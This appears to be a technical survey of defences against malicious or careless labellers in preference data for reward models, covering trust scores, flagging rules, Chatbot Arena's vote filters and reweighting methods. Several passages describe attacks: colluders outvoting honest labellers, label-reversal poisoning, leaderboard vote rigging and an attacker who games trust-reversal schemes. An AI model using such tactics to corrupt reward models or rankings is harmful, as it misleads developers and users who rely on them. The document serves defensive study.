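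But if the colluders have already won ten questions, the new confidence value for the first question is 0.965, so the system asks it again only about once in 29 visits. Even if it does ask again and the newcomers again answer four to one for "bad", "good" wins by 0.75 to 0.25, although six of the ten people said "bad". The review model can therefore correct an early mistake if it acts quickly, but the longer a group has controlled the answers, the less often the system checks them and the less effect each check has.

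The result also depends on whom the system asks. The 2022 paper describes asking more and different trainers, but its grid experiment had only five, and all of them answered every time. Simulated trainers can give a fresh answer to a repeated question with the same probability of being right, whereas a real person would probably repeat their first answer and a colluder certainly would. The published formulas pool the old and new groups as sets of people and do not cover someone who changes their mind and is then on both sides. An operator would do better to send a review to people who have not already judged the item.

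A fixed collection of preference pairs needs another change, because no agent returns to a pair and triggers a review. The operator would have to schedule reviews, for example by going through the collection at intervals and still selecting each pair with a probability of 1 minus its confidence value.

### Changing old evidence without new answers

The printed algorithm also updates trust when the system decides not to ask again. Suppose the colluders have won two questions and the agent returns to the first. The recalculated confidence value, 0.46, replaces the original 0.2 in everyone's evidence. The colluders' trust then rises from 0.60 to 0.64, even though nobody has given a new answer. Leaving out the first question's own evidence, to avoid counting it twice, would lower the new confidence value to 0.35.

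Guo extends this to every past decision in a later version of the method, which also chooses which advisors to pay for. After each new question, the system recalculates the old ones with the current trust scores and replaces the evidence, repeating this until the scores settle. The procedure resembles the alternating estimates of the Dawid-Skene model and has the same advantage, which is that later trust scores can be used to correct assessments made before there was any evidence about whom to trust.

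Going through the old questions again until the scores settle also removes the caution from early decisions. In the example with ten identical splits, the first question originally counted as only a fifth of a checked answer. Afterward it counts as almost a full one, and the colluders' trust rises from 0.89 to about 0.92.

The published stopping rule also needs a correction. It adds up the signed changes in trust and stops when the total is at or below a small threshold. If three people's scores fell by 0.1 each and two people's rose by 0.1 each, the total would be −0.1 and the process would stop, although all five scores were still changing. Adding up the absolute values of the changes avoids this.

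### More than two possible answers

Guo's thesis also adapts the calculation to questions with several options. The weighted vote works as before. The Bayesian part has to divide the chance that a labeller is wrong, 1 − t, among the other options. With four equally likely options, a labeller with a trust score of 0.25 is no more accurate than someone clicking at random, so their answer should leave the probabilities unchanged. Dividing 1 − t by three does this because it gives 0.25 for all four options. Using 1 − t for each of the other three would make each of them three times as likely as the one the labeller chose.

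With n options, a labeller's answer is evidence against the option they chose only when their trust is below 1/n. This evidence is weaker when there are more than two options. If a labeller who always lies chooses A from four options, that rules out A but leaves the other three possible.

The confidence value changes too, and each option now has its own. The system takes the option's probability and subtracts an average of the other options' probabilities, in which the likelier ones have more weight:

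confidence value of option o = P(o) − (sum of P(k)² over the other options) / (sum of P(k) over the other options)

In Guo's example, three options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and confidence values of 0.53, about −0.42 and −0.49. People who chose the first option gain 0.53 in alpha. Those who chose the second gain about 0.42 in beta, and those who chose the third gain 0.49 in beta. With two options, the formula gives the same result as the original one.

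With three or more options, users who chose a losing answer can also gain trust. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the runner-up has a confidence value of 0.025, so its supporters gain a little alpha although the system rejected their answer. The supporters of the third option gain 0.28 in beta. This treats sincere dissenters who back a popular alternative more leniently, but it also benefits an attacker whose false answer comes a close second.

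## Deciding when to flag a labeller as malicious

Guo and colleagues give every labeller a trust score but don't set a threshold for flagging someone as malicious. An operator who wants to act on the scores has to add a rule, and that rule determines which honest labellers the system will flag.

### Three flagging rules

The simplest rule flags anyone whose trust score falls below a fixed level, such as 0.3, regardless of how much evidence the score is based on. At a base rate of 0.5, a newcomer who gets the first two questions wrong has a trust score of 0.25 and would be flagged. An honest labeller who is right 80% of the time will make the same two mistakes about one time in 25.

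A second rule flags a labeller only when disbelief is high and uncertainty is low, for example disbelief above 0.6 and uncertainty below 0.15. Uncertainty takes 12 answers to fall below 0.15, so this rule cannot flag anyone sooner.

The third rule uses the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that the labeller's true accuracy is below 0.5, and flags the labeller if that probability exceeds 95%. When the base rate is 0.5 and the counts are whole numbers, this probability can be calculated as a chance of getting heads in tosses of a fair coin. For 2 right answers and 14 wrong ones, it equals the chance of at least 3 heads in 17 tosses, which is about 0.999, so the rule flags the labeller. For 3 right and 7 wrong, it equals the chance of at least 4 heads in 11 tosses, which is about 0.89, so the rule does not.

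| Right | Wrong | Trust | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability that accuracy is below 0.5 | Rules that flag the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 | Low trust |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.89 | None |
| 2 | 14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.999 | All three |
| 450 | 550 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.999 | Probability |
| 97 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Almost 0 | None |

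The third rule would flag the labeller with 450 right answers, who almost certainly does slightly worse than chance, but that is a poor reason to suspect malice. The operator could instead test whether accuracy is below 0.3, which would clear this labeller but require more evidence to flag others. For 2 right and 14 wrong answers, the probability that accuracy is below 0.3 is about 0.92, so a 95% rule would no longer flag that record either.

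The last labeller might be the attacker who reverses 3 chosen answers in 100. None of the rules catches this labeller unless the operator applies them to each topic separately.

Checking after every answer gives each labeller many chances to fail. Given enough answers, someone who clicks at random is certain to cross the 95% line. The operator should check only a few times and demand stronger evidence each time.

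### Why the probabilities are approximate

The third rule treats alpha and beta as counts of independent trials. That is reasonable for gold questions, but Guo and colleagues' system adds confidence values, rather than whole answers, to the totals, and the decisions behind those values influence one another.

Suppose the confidence value is 0.2 on every question, which means the system gives its own answer a 60% chance of being right. If that figure is accurate, a labeller who is always wrong matches the system's answer whenever the system is also wrong, which is 40% of the time. After 100 questions, this labeller has an alpha of about 8 and a beta of about 12. Under the third rule, the probability that their accuracy is below 0.5 is only 0.81, although they were wrong all 100 times.

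The rule can also be far too confident. In the earlier example, three colluders outvoted two honest labellers on every question. After seven questions, each honest labeller has an alpha of 0 and a beta of about 4.1, so the rule gives a probability of 0.97 that their accuracy is below 0.5 and would flag them both. The seven disagreements are not independent evidence, because each wrong decision made the next one more likely.

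An operator who wants a probability that can support an accusation should calculate it only from gold questions and audits. Evidence from agreement between labellers is better for choosing whom to audit.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose 10 of 1,000 labellers are malicious, and a rule flags 95% of the malicious labellers and 2% of the others. On average, it will flag 9.5 malicious labellers and 19.8 innocent ones, so only about a third of the labellers it flags will be malicious.

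The result depends heavily on how common malicious labellers are. If they made up 10% of the crowd, 84% of the labellers flagged by the same rule would be malicious. If they made up 0.1%, less than 5% of those flagged would be. For 90% of flagged labellers to be malicious when 1% of the crowd is, the rule could flag only about one in 1,000 innocent labellers.

The third rule's 0.999 is therefore not the probability that a labeller is malicious. It is also a poor estimate of the probability that their accuracy is below 0.5, because the calculation starts by assuming that half of all newcomers are below that level. If the true share is 1%, and accuracies are spread evenly on each side of 0.5, the probability is 0.90 for the record with 2 right and 14 wrong, and 0.07 for the record with 3 right and 7 wrong.

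A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. In that case, putting the 29 flagged labellers through another test with the same error rates would leave about nine malicious labellers and, on average, fewer than one innocent labeller. But a sincere labeller who failed the first test because of an unusual preference would probably fail a similar test too, so the second check should use different evidence.

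### The voter test on Chatbot Arena

The voting site Chatbot Arena provides a rare published trial of a flagging rule on real users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. In its simplest form, a vote counts as 1 if the user prefers the second model and 0 if they prefer the first. For each new vote, the test calculates

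p = (1 + earlier votes on this pair that are at least as high as the new one) / (1 + all earlier votes on this pair)

A small p means that few earlier users voted that way. The test then combines the user's votes with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling such figures:

M = −2 × (sum of the natural logarithms of p)

The test checks M at five points in the first 100 votes and flags the user if M reaches a threshold at any of them. It chooses the points at random so that nobody can prepare for them. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, with the permitted false-alarm rate, α, divided by five because there are five checks.

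As printed, the formula increases M for a surprising vote only when the vote is for the second model. If only 10% of earlier users preferred the second model, a vote for it adds about 4.6 to M, but if 90% preferred it, a vote for the first model has a p of 1 and adds nothing. The threshold is also very hard to reach when the models are evenly matched. An honest user would almost never vote for the second model in all 50 of their battles between such models, yet someone who did would have an M of about 69, while the threshold at an α of 0.1 is about 131.

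For the trial, Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At an α of 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. About 90% of the flags were therefore correct, a figure the researchers mislabel as the true positive rate. The test missed the other 12 anomalous users, which they attribute to people behaving abnormally only some of the time.

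The flags looked accurate partly because half the sample was anomalous. If only 1% of users were anomalous, and the test still caught 52% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of normal users, only about one flag in nine would be right. The 4% comes from a single wrongly flagged person, so the real rate could be much lower or higher. The trial also measured how well the test detected spam, because the researchers chose the anomalous users for their prompts and not for any attempt to change the ranking. The test identifies users by internet address, so it treats everyone who shares an office connection as one voter.

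### What voting platforms have done since

*SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing answers based on scientific literature, uses the same test. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a site where people vote on computer-generated 3D models, uses a simpler test that measures how often each user agrees with the community. It flags a user only if an ordinary user would produce such a record by chance less than once in 100,000 times. If ordinary users agreed with the consensus on 70% of votes, someone with 100 votes would be flagged only if they agreed on fewer than half.

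This test flagged 31 of 8,096 users, or 0.38%, which does not match the paper's claim that 99.75% of users are authentic. The threshold is so strict that the test should flag fewer than one user in a crowd of that size by chance, so most of the 31 probably vote differently from the rest. The platform calls this fraud detection, but people with unusual taste in 3D models could fail the test without committing fraud.

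*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes another test for Chatbot Arena. The defender uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to produce a given voting record. They then simulate many ordinary users and flag a real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are as improbable as that user's. In tests on Arena data, this could identify an attacker who voted for one model whenever it appeared and voted at random in other battles. An attacker who followed the public ranking in those other battles easily avoided detection.

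The test checks only for improbable voting records. If the favourite normally gets 75% of the votes, an ordinary user votes against it in a quarter of battles. An attacker can use that whole quarter to promote a weak model and vote for the favourite in the rest, and their record will look no less probable than anyone else's.

The researchers propose publishing a slightly altered ranking. An attacker who copies it will repeat its errors, which the defender can look for. Larger alterations made attackers easier to detect but also made the public ranking less accurate, a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish a ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) adds that tests of individual users become less effective when an attacker spreads votes over several accounts.

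In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena said it planned to add statistical methods and optional logins to the site's defences. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" on 17 September 2025. The stated aim was to remove arbitrary votes that did not reflect the quality of the answers, which describes carelessness better than malice. In January 2026 Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently, and in March it announced that only the person who wrote a prompt could vote on the resulting videos. This restriction leaves less agreement between voters to check.

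The changelog entries give no threshold and no count of the users affected, so outsiders cannot work out how often the filter is wrong. In January 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, and without confirmed attackers even they would struggle to measure how many a filter catches.

### What a low score cannot show

All these tests measure how far someone's answers differ from a reference, such as the crowd's verdict or an answer key, but not why they differ. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024) illustrate this problem in *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, which studies a network of programs that share their beliefs about what they observe. The researchers model a malicious program as one whose observations come from a different state of the world, and use the shared beliefs to infer which programs fit that description. A camera pointed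 at the wrong object would also fit it, and they note that the same techniques can locate malfunctioning programs.

Sincere disagreement is also common among careful people. Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to judge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, and to check facts with a search engine. The students agreed with each other on 89.8% of battles against one model and 79.4% against the other, where the crowd agreed with one of the students more often (83.1%). The researchers attribute most of the students' disagreements to prompts without a single right answer. A labeller who differs from an expert on a fifth of battles like these may be as careful as another expert.

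The pattern of a labeller's errors says more about their cause than the score does.

| | Carelessness | Misread instruction | Sincere minority view | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Mixed, or towards one button | Reversed throughout | Towards a consistent preference | Towards an outcome the attacker wants |
| Topic | Any | Wherever the instruction applies | Mostly contested questions | The target, sometimes including questions with clear answers |
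| Timing | Often with hurried answers | From the start until someone explains the task | Fairly steady | May begin after a period of good work |
| Other accounts | Little in common | Shared with people who got the same instruction | Shared with people of similar views | May repeat the same unusual errors |

The columns overlap, so an operator should look for several signs that fit together. The Dawid-Skene model's error table, which Ibrahim and colleagues call a confusion matrix, shows the direction of a labeller's errors. If honest mistakes are equally likely to go either way, ten of them will all go the same way about once in 500 times. In a crowd of 1,000 honest labellers with ten mistakes each, about two would therefore look suspicious by chance. Someone who sincerely prefers longer answers would also look suspicious.

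Shared errors can be stronger evidence. Suppose two accounts answer the same 100 questions and each gets ten wrong. If their errors are independent, they should share about one. The probability of sharing eight by chance is about one in 100 million. Before treating this as collusion, the operator should check whether other labellers made the same mistakes, because many people make the same mistake on a difficult question. The operator also needs a strict threshold, since 1,000 labellers form 499,500 pairs. A test that wrongly flags one pair in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 500 pairs.

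Some innocent explanations are easy to test. If the operator repeats a question with the two answers swapped, someone who always clicks the left-hand button will appear to change their mind, while a sincere dissenter will probably choose the same answer again. Restating the instructions should quickly improve the work of someone who had misread them. These checks can rule out innocent causes, but a patient attacker can imitate a sincere dissenter or pretend to have misunderstood.

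### Human review and appeal

When two flags in three may be wrong, the operator should review a flagged labeller before deciding that they are malicious. In the earlier example, about 29 people out of 1,000 would need a review, which is far less work than checking everyone. The operator can limit a flagged labeller's influence until the review is done.

The reviewer should see the labeller's answers as well as the score, and examine questions that the flagging rule did not use. Mixing in records from unflagged labellers, without telling the reviewer which are which, would also help. If the reviewer finds signs of malice just as often in those records, the review adds no evidence that the flagged labellers are malicious.

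Reviewers need to check more than a few contested answers before flagging a labeller. An honest labeller who agrees with the reviewer on 80% of contested questions will still disagree on at least four out of ten about one time in eight. A clear factual error is stronger evidence of malice than a disputed preference, and repeated factual errors that all favour the same outcome are stronger still.

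Other labellers can also report suspected attackers. The workers behind the Chorus assistant asked for a way to identify the people and conversations they wanted to report. After Huang and colleagues added a contact address and reference numbers, they received more reports and found problems faster. Attackers could use the same channel to accuse honest labellers, so a report should prompt a check of the accused labeller's answers but should not by itself lower trust in that labeller.

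An appeal lets a flagged labeller explain their answers. The operator would need to tell the person about the flag, describe the type of problem and let a different reviewer decide. Showing the exact questions would make the accusation easier to answer, but it could reveal which are gold questions. The operator could show a few gold questions that it is ready to retire. If an appeal succeeds, the operator should correct the evidence that led to the flag, or the same rule will soon flag the person again.

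Arena does not appear to offer voters anything like this. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, sets out when the site will remove a model from the ranking, but includes no notice, review or appeal for people whose votes the filter removes. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites people to vote as often as they like and says every vote helps, but does not mention the filter. An unpaid voter whom the filter wrongly excludes loses only some influence over a ranking. On a paid platform, the same mistake could cost someone their income, so the case for an appeal is much stronger.

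## What to do with feedback from labellers who are not trusted

An operator who distrusts a labeller can remove their feedback, give it less weight, reverse it or ask more people. Suppose two labellers with trust scores of 0.8 disagree about a pair, one choosing A and the other B. A third labeller, who has the adversary's score of 0.167 from the earlier table of records, chooses A. Each of the operator's four options leads to a different result.

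| Response to the third answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove it | A and B tie |
| Count it as 0.167 of a vote | A leads with 55% of the vote |
| Reverse it, using Bayes' rule | B leads with a probability of 0.83 |
| Remove it and ask another labeller with a score of 0.8 | The new labeller's choice leads with a probability of 0.8 |

If the third labeller lies constantly, reversing their answer is right and the weighted vote favours the wrong answer. If they click at random and got their low score through bad luck, their answer carries no information and the tie is correct. The best response depends on the cause of the errors, which cannot be determined from the score.

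### Removing feedback

Removing all of a labeller's feedback suits spammers and confirmed attackers, who may have no honest information to offer, but it can also discard many honest labels. Suppose the operator catches all 30 accounts from the earlier example, each of which reversed 3 of its 100 labels. Removing their feedback discards 90 reversed labels and 2,910 honest ones. That is probably still worthwhile, because the operator can't tell which 90 are false and can buy replacements.

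Discarding a labeller's feedback is less worthwhile when the labeller is only biased, not malicious. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) criticises an earlier method that discards every label from workers who favour one side of the screen. Some of these workers do so only when they are confused or tired, so the method throws away good answers. The paper's model, factorBT, estimates how often each worker reacts to an irrelevant feature such as screen position, and still learns from the rest of the worker's answers.

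Removing labellers who sincerely disagree with the majority distorts the reward. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer A to B, the fitted Bradley-Terry gap between their rewards is about 1. Removing ten of the 27 who prefer B raises the gap to 1.46, which makes the labellers appear to agree more than they do.

Deleting labels from a dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The developer has to retrain the reward model without those labels, then repeat the reinforcement learning from a version of the language model that was not trained with the old reward model. This is possible only if the developer has recorded which account supplied each label and which labels went into each model.

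An operator can instead remove individual labels without scoring the labellers. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker has arbitrarily altered a share ε of the data. The method fits a reward model and repeatedly drops the share ε of comparisons that fit it worst. It then plans with a reinforcement learning method designed to tolerate the remaining error. When the data covers all situations evenly, the bound on the lost reward grows almost in proportion to ε. Under a weaker condition it grows with the fourth root of ε, so cutting the corrupted share from 5% to 0.3% only halves the bound. The proofs cover only linear models and a fixed dataset.

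Dropping the labels with the highest loss is poorly suited to defending against RankPoison, which reverses the labels on pairs with nearly equal scores. When two answers score exactly equally, a label has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer it favours. An honest minority label on a pair that splits 73 to 27 has a loss of 1.31, so the method would drop it before the reversed label.

Another option is to keep every label but tie it to the person who gave it. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, trained models to predict how each person would judge a text's sentiment. They used a dataset with 82 annotators and simulated attackers who labelled texts containing certain common words as negative. With up to half of the annotators malicious, the personalised models predicted genuine users' judgements better than an ordinary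 model did, and the advantage grew with the number of attackers. This approach suits products that adapt to each user, but developers training a shared reward model must still decide whose preferences to trust.

### Giving feedback less weight

Lowering the weight of a labeller's feedback is a natural way to handle someone who is careless or has a short record, because the operator doesn't have to decide whether that person is hostile. But in a weighted vote, an attacker with enough accounts can win even if each account has little trust. For example, five accounts with trust scores of 0.167 together outvote one labeller with a score of 0.8.

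A trust score can also enter the training of a reward model. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Let Δ be the score of the answer the labeller chose minus the score of the other answer, and let σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for one label is −log σ(Δ). With a trust score t it becomes

loss = −log[t·σ(Δ) + (1 − t)·σ(−Δ)]

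The expression in brackets is the probability of this label if the labeller reports their real preference with probability t and the opposite otherwise. When t is 1, this gives the usual loss. When t is 0.5, the expression equals 0.5 whatever the scores are, so the label has no effect. When t is below 0.5, training lowers the score of the chosen answer relative to the other.

The table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap towards the chosen answer.

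| Trust score | Model has no preference (Δ = 0) | Model strongly prefers the other answer (Δ = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.167 | −0.33 | −0.01 |

The more strongly a fully trusted labeller's label contradicts the model, the more it changes the model. At a trust score of 0.75, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect, because the formula treats it as a false report. This limits the damage from false labels, but honest labellers with moderate scores will also struggle to correct the model once it has learned a wrong reward from attackers.

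The formula comes from CrowdBT, a 2013 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that ranks a fixed set of items and learns each worker's t together with the items' scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses CrowdBT as a standard comparison, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model of rater quality for the same kind of data. This report uses a subjective-logic trust score as t for illustration, and none of these works tested that method.

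The correction can be exact if t is accurate. In the earlier example, where 10% of labels came from people who always chose the answer they thought was worse, the fitted gap fell from 1 to 0.77. Setting t to 0.9 for every label restores the gap to 1, even though the operator has not identified any of the liars.

But t should reflect only false reports, because σ(Δ) already accounts for honest disagreement. Suppose everyone is honest and 73% of them prefer A, but the operator sets t to 0.75 because labellers usually agree with the consensus about three-quarters of the time. The fitted gap is then 3.2 instead of 1. If t is 0.7, the gap grows without limit, because the formula cannot produce 73% agreement when 30% of reports are assumed to be false. The safest way to estimate t is therefore to use gold questions that nearly every honest person would answer correctly.

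Newcomers' labels have no effect at a base rate of 0.5, so if every labeller is new, the reward model learns nothing. The operator could use past newcomers' records to set a higher base rate, or hold back a newcomer's labels until there is some evidence of that person's reliability.

### Reversing feedback

Reversing a labeller's answers is most useful when the labeller is consistently wrong for an innocent reason, such as mixing up the two buttons. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* similarly reports that its method still gained information when some trainers were adversarial. The operator has to notice when the error stops, though. If someone explains the buttons and the labeller starts answering correctly, the system will keep reversing the answers until new evidence outweighs the old score. Starting a new record after the explanation avoids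 this.

An attacker who expects reversal can steer the result by answering correctly. Suppose they answer 100 questions they do not care about, 90 of them wrongly, and the operator marks every answer accurately. At a base rate of 0.5, their trust score is 11/102, or 0.108. They then reach a question where the right answer is B but they want A to win, so they answer B. Because their score is so low, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A by 8.3. An honest labeller with a score of 0.8 also answers B, which only divides those odds by four, so A wins with a probability of 0.67.

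If the operator scores labellers against the combined answer, the attacker's true answer now counts as another mistake, which gives their next answer more influence. The honest labeller also loses trust. The attacker doesn't need to see their own trust score, because they can make it low by getting enough easy questions wrong.

The simplest safeguard is to treat every trust score below 0.5 as 0.5 when combining answers with Bayes' rule or training a reward model. This discards the information in a constant liar's answers but also removes the attacker's influence. Reversing a labeller's answers is safer when recent gold questions on the same topic support it and the operator has found an innocent explanation for the wrong answers.

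### Asking more people, and paying for it

Collecting more opinions helps most when the operator knows little about the labellers or a wrong answer would have serious consequences. But if most labellers lie, collecting more opinions makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if 60% of a large pool always lie and the rest are always right, the majority of five people is right 32% of the time and the majority of 25 people only 15% of the time.

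Extra answers also cost money. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2023), in *MADDM*, add a rule for choosing which advisers to pay to their method of combining answers. Each decision has a gain if it is right and a loss if it is wrong, and each adviser has a price. For every adviser, the system draws a random value t′ from the Beta distribution that represents their record. It then calculates

expected contribution = (2t′ − 1) × ½ × (shift if they say "good" + shift if they say "bad") × (gain + loss)

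where a shift is how far that answer would move the system's probability. The system subtracts the price, asks the adviser with the highest result, updates the probability and repeats the calculation. It stops when nobody's expected contribution exceeds their price.

The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, gives new advisers a chance because their draws vary widely. An adviser whose draw is below 0.5 has a negative contribution, so the system rarely hires known liars again. MADDM stops paying for bad advice, even though the Bayesian part of its calculation could reverse that advice.

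Suppose a decision gains or loses 100, and every adviser costs 18 and has a long record of being right 90% of the time. The first adviser's expected contribution is 64 and the second's is 39, so the system hires both. If they agree, a third would contribute about 8, so the system stops. If they disagree, it keeps hiring until one answer leads by two. This takes 2.4 advisers on average and makes the decision right 98.8% of the time, for an average profit of about 54, compared with 62 if the system stopped after one adviser.

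The rule as printed leads to overspending here because it scores answers by how far they could move the probability rather than by how much they improve the decision. Some of the extra money still buys evidence about the advisers, which may help with later decisions.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 decisions with 30 simulated advisers, whose average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 1. More accurate advisers tended to charge more. One competing method used five advisers for every decision, and another spent 10% of the decision's value on advisers. Both chose advisers by cost-effectiveness and combined their answers with expectation-maximisation, the alternating procedure usually used to fit the Dawid-Skene model. A third method took a simple majority of three random advisers. The table gives average utilities in the paper's units.

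| Setting | MADDM | Five advisers | 10% budget | Three at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses average 100 | 5.19 | 3.76 | 2.85 | 3.27 |
| The same, with everyone answering the opening questions | 7.09 | 5.15 | 6.26 | 3.24 |
| Gains and losses average 500 | 42.69 | 30.89 | 35.46 | 34.16 |
| The same, with everyone answering the opening questions | 44.97 | 38.89 | 37.58 | 34.14 |

MADDM had the best average in every setting, and 527 of 600 comparisons with rival methods showed a statistically significant difference. Some of those differences may have favoured a rival, because three random advisers beat all the trust-based methods when average accuracy was low. Guo and colleagues explain that bad advisers had made the trust scores misleading. The rival methods also combined answers differently, so the results don't show how much of MADDM's advantage comes from its hiring rule.

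### Rivals that score labellers from a batch of answers

The Dawid-Skene model records a labeller's error rates separately for good and bad actions, which a single trust score cannot do. Suppose a labeller says "good" 95% of the time when an action is good and 60% of the time when it is bad. If half of all actions are good, the labeller is right 67.5% of the time, and a trust score of 0.675 would about double the odds of whichever answer they gave. With separate error rates, a "good" from this labeller multiplies the odds that the action is good by only 1.6, while a "bad" multiplies the odds that it is bad by eight.

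This level of detail requires more data. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of labels required grows with the number of labellers times the square of the number of options, so ten options need about 25 times as many labels as two. The model gives a probability for each possible answer, but in its standard form it doesn't show how much evidence supports a labeller's error rates, so three correct answers out of three can look as good as 300 out of 300.

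*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) starts from the earlier formula for agreement between peers, which multiplies two labellers' skills. A labeller's skill is 2p − 1, where p is their probability of being right. A table of these products is called a rank-one matrix. An adversary can corrupt every entry in their own row and column, but not the entries for pairs of honest labellers.

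Their algorithm begins with a guess at everyone's skill. For each labeller, it divides the entry shared with each peer by that peer's estimated skill, which gives one estimate of the labeller's skill per peer. It discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest and repeats. Suppose a labeller has honest peers with skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the shared entries are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24. Each entry then implies that the labeller's skill is 0.6. If an adversary's entry implies 1.8, the algorithm discards that estimate. The final vote gives negative weight to anyone with a negative skill, so this method also reverses the labels of people who lie consistently.

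In theory, the share of adversaries the method can tolerate shrinks very slowly as the crowd grows, and is still about 16% with ten billion workers. This assumes that work is assigned randomly and that workers share enough tasks to measure their agreement accurately. When Ma and Olshevsky added simulated adversaries to 17 public datasets, their method beat 12 others on 16 of them. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable. On five large datasets, the method tolerated corruption of around half of the workers. Without added adversaries, it was not always the best. The most damaging attackers were wrong more often than right, coordinated closely and shared tasks with many other workers.

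### Learning trust together with the reward

TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither repeated labels nor a separate scoring step. It learns a reward model and a trust value for each labeller at the same time, from comparisons between two stretches of an agent's behaviour. The predicted probability that labeller k prefers the first stretch is

σ(αₖ × Δ)

where Δ is now the first stretch's reward minus the second's, and αₖ is the labeller's trust value. A positive value means trust, a value near zero means ignore, and a negative value means reverse. Each comparison moves αₖ in proportion to

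(y − σ(αₖΔ)) × Δ

where y is 1 if the labeller preferred the first stretch and 0 otherwise. Agreement with the current reward pushes trust up, disagreement pushes it down, and a random clicker's pushes roughly cancel. To keep training stable, the method limits the size of the values and divides them by the largest, so that at least one labeller always has a trust of 1 or −1. It also gives labellers with values near zero less weight in the reward's loss.

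This formula describes a different kind of error from CrowdBT's. A labeller with an α of 0.5 agrees with the reward 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 6. In the CrowdBT formula, a labeller with a t of 0.8 agrees 64% and 80% of the time at the same gaps. An α below 1 therefore describes someone who judges close pairs poorly. CrowdBT better describes someone who sometimes clicks without looking, and neither formula describes someone who lies about only one topic.

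Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the labels fit a correct reward and its opposite equally well. An agent that trains on the opposite reward learns to do the wrong thing. Hosseini and colleagues therefore require that reliable labellers outnumber adversarial ones. The reward starts at zero and all labellers have equal influence early on, so the larger group sets its direction. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

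A few trusted labels could also be enough to tell whether a reward or its opposite is correct. If the correct reward agrees with the trusted label on 70% of pairs, its opposite agrees on 30%, and 50 pairs with trusted labels would identify the correct one more than 99% of the time.

The main experiments simulated two robot-arm tasks and a running cheetah. Four simulated labellers judged separate sets of comparisons. Three were reliable, and the fourth either reversed every answer or answered at random. Hosseini and colleagues ran each test ten times. They compared their method with PEBBLE, which treats all labellers as equally reliable; with RIME and MCP, which reduce the effect of unreliable comparisons; and with an agent trained on the true reward.

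When one labeller always lied, TriTrust-PBRL came close to the agent trained on the true reward at sweeping an object into a target, a task that PEBBLE failed to learn. RIME and MCP performed better than PEBBLE but worse than TriTrust-PBRL. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. On the cheetah task, it beat the other preference methods but fell short of the true-reward agent, and its trust values were still changing when training ended. When the unreliable labeller answered at random instead of lying, TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was much smaller. RIME matched it for much of the sweeping task, and all the preference methods performed similarly on the cheetah task.

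Another test used a simulated walker, five labellers and between 500 and 10,000 comparisons. Crowds with mostly reliable labellers did well with 500 to 1,000 comparisons, while a crowd of two reliable labellers and three random ones needed 10,000. When adversaries dominated, performance stayed low however many comparisons were used. In some mixed crowds, performance improved at 5,000 comparisons but fell again at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward may have misdirected later data collection.

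The adversaries in these tests lied every time, which made them the easiest kind to reverse. Each labeller has a single trust value, so someone who lies in 3 answers out of 100 would keep a high one, and someone who earned a negative value could steer the reward by telling the truth. The proof that the labels determine the reward, apart from its direction and a constant, requires labellers to share some comparisons. They shared none in the experiments, so the proof doesn't explain why the method worked there.

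TriTrust-PBRL also does not distinguish newcomers from people who have long clicked at random, since both can have a trust value near zero. Because the value largest in magnitude is always 1 or −1, the method cannot give everyone a value near zero.

### The methods side by side

Crowd-PrefRL also works while the agent is learning. It estimates each user's reliability, combines several users' judgements of the same comparison, and can identify groups with minority views. Hosseini and colleagues note that in its tests every user judged every comparison, which would be expensive with a large crowd. They also describe two methods for language models, RE-PO and RGPO, that estimate annotators' reliability and use it to adjust the training updates.

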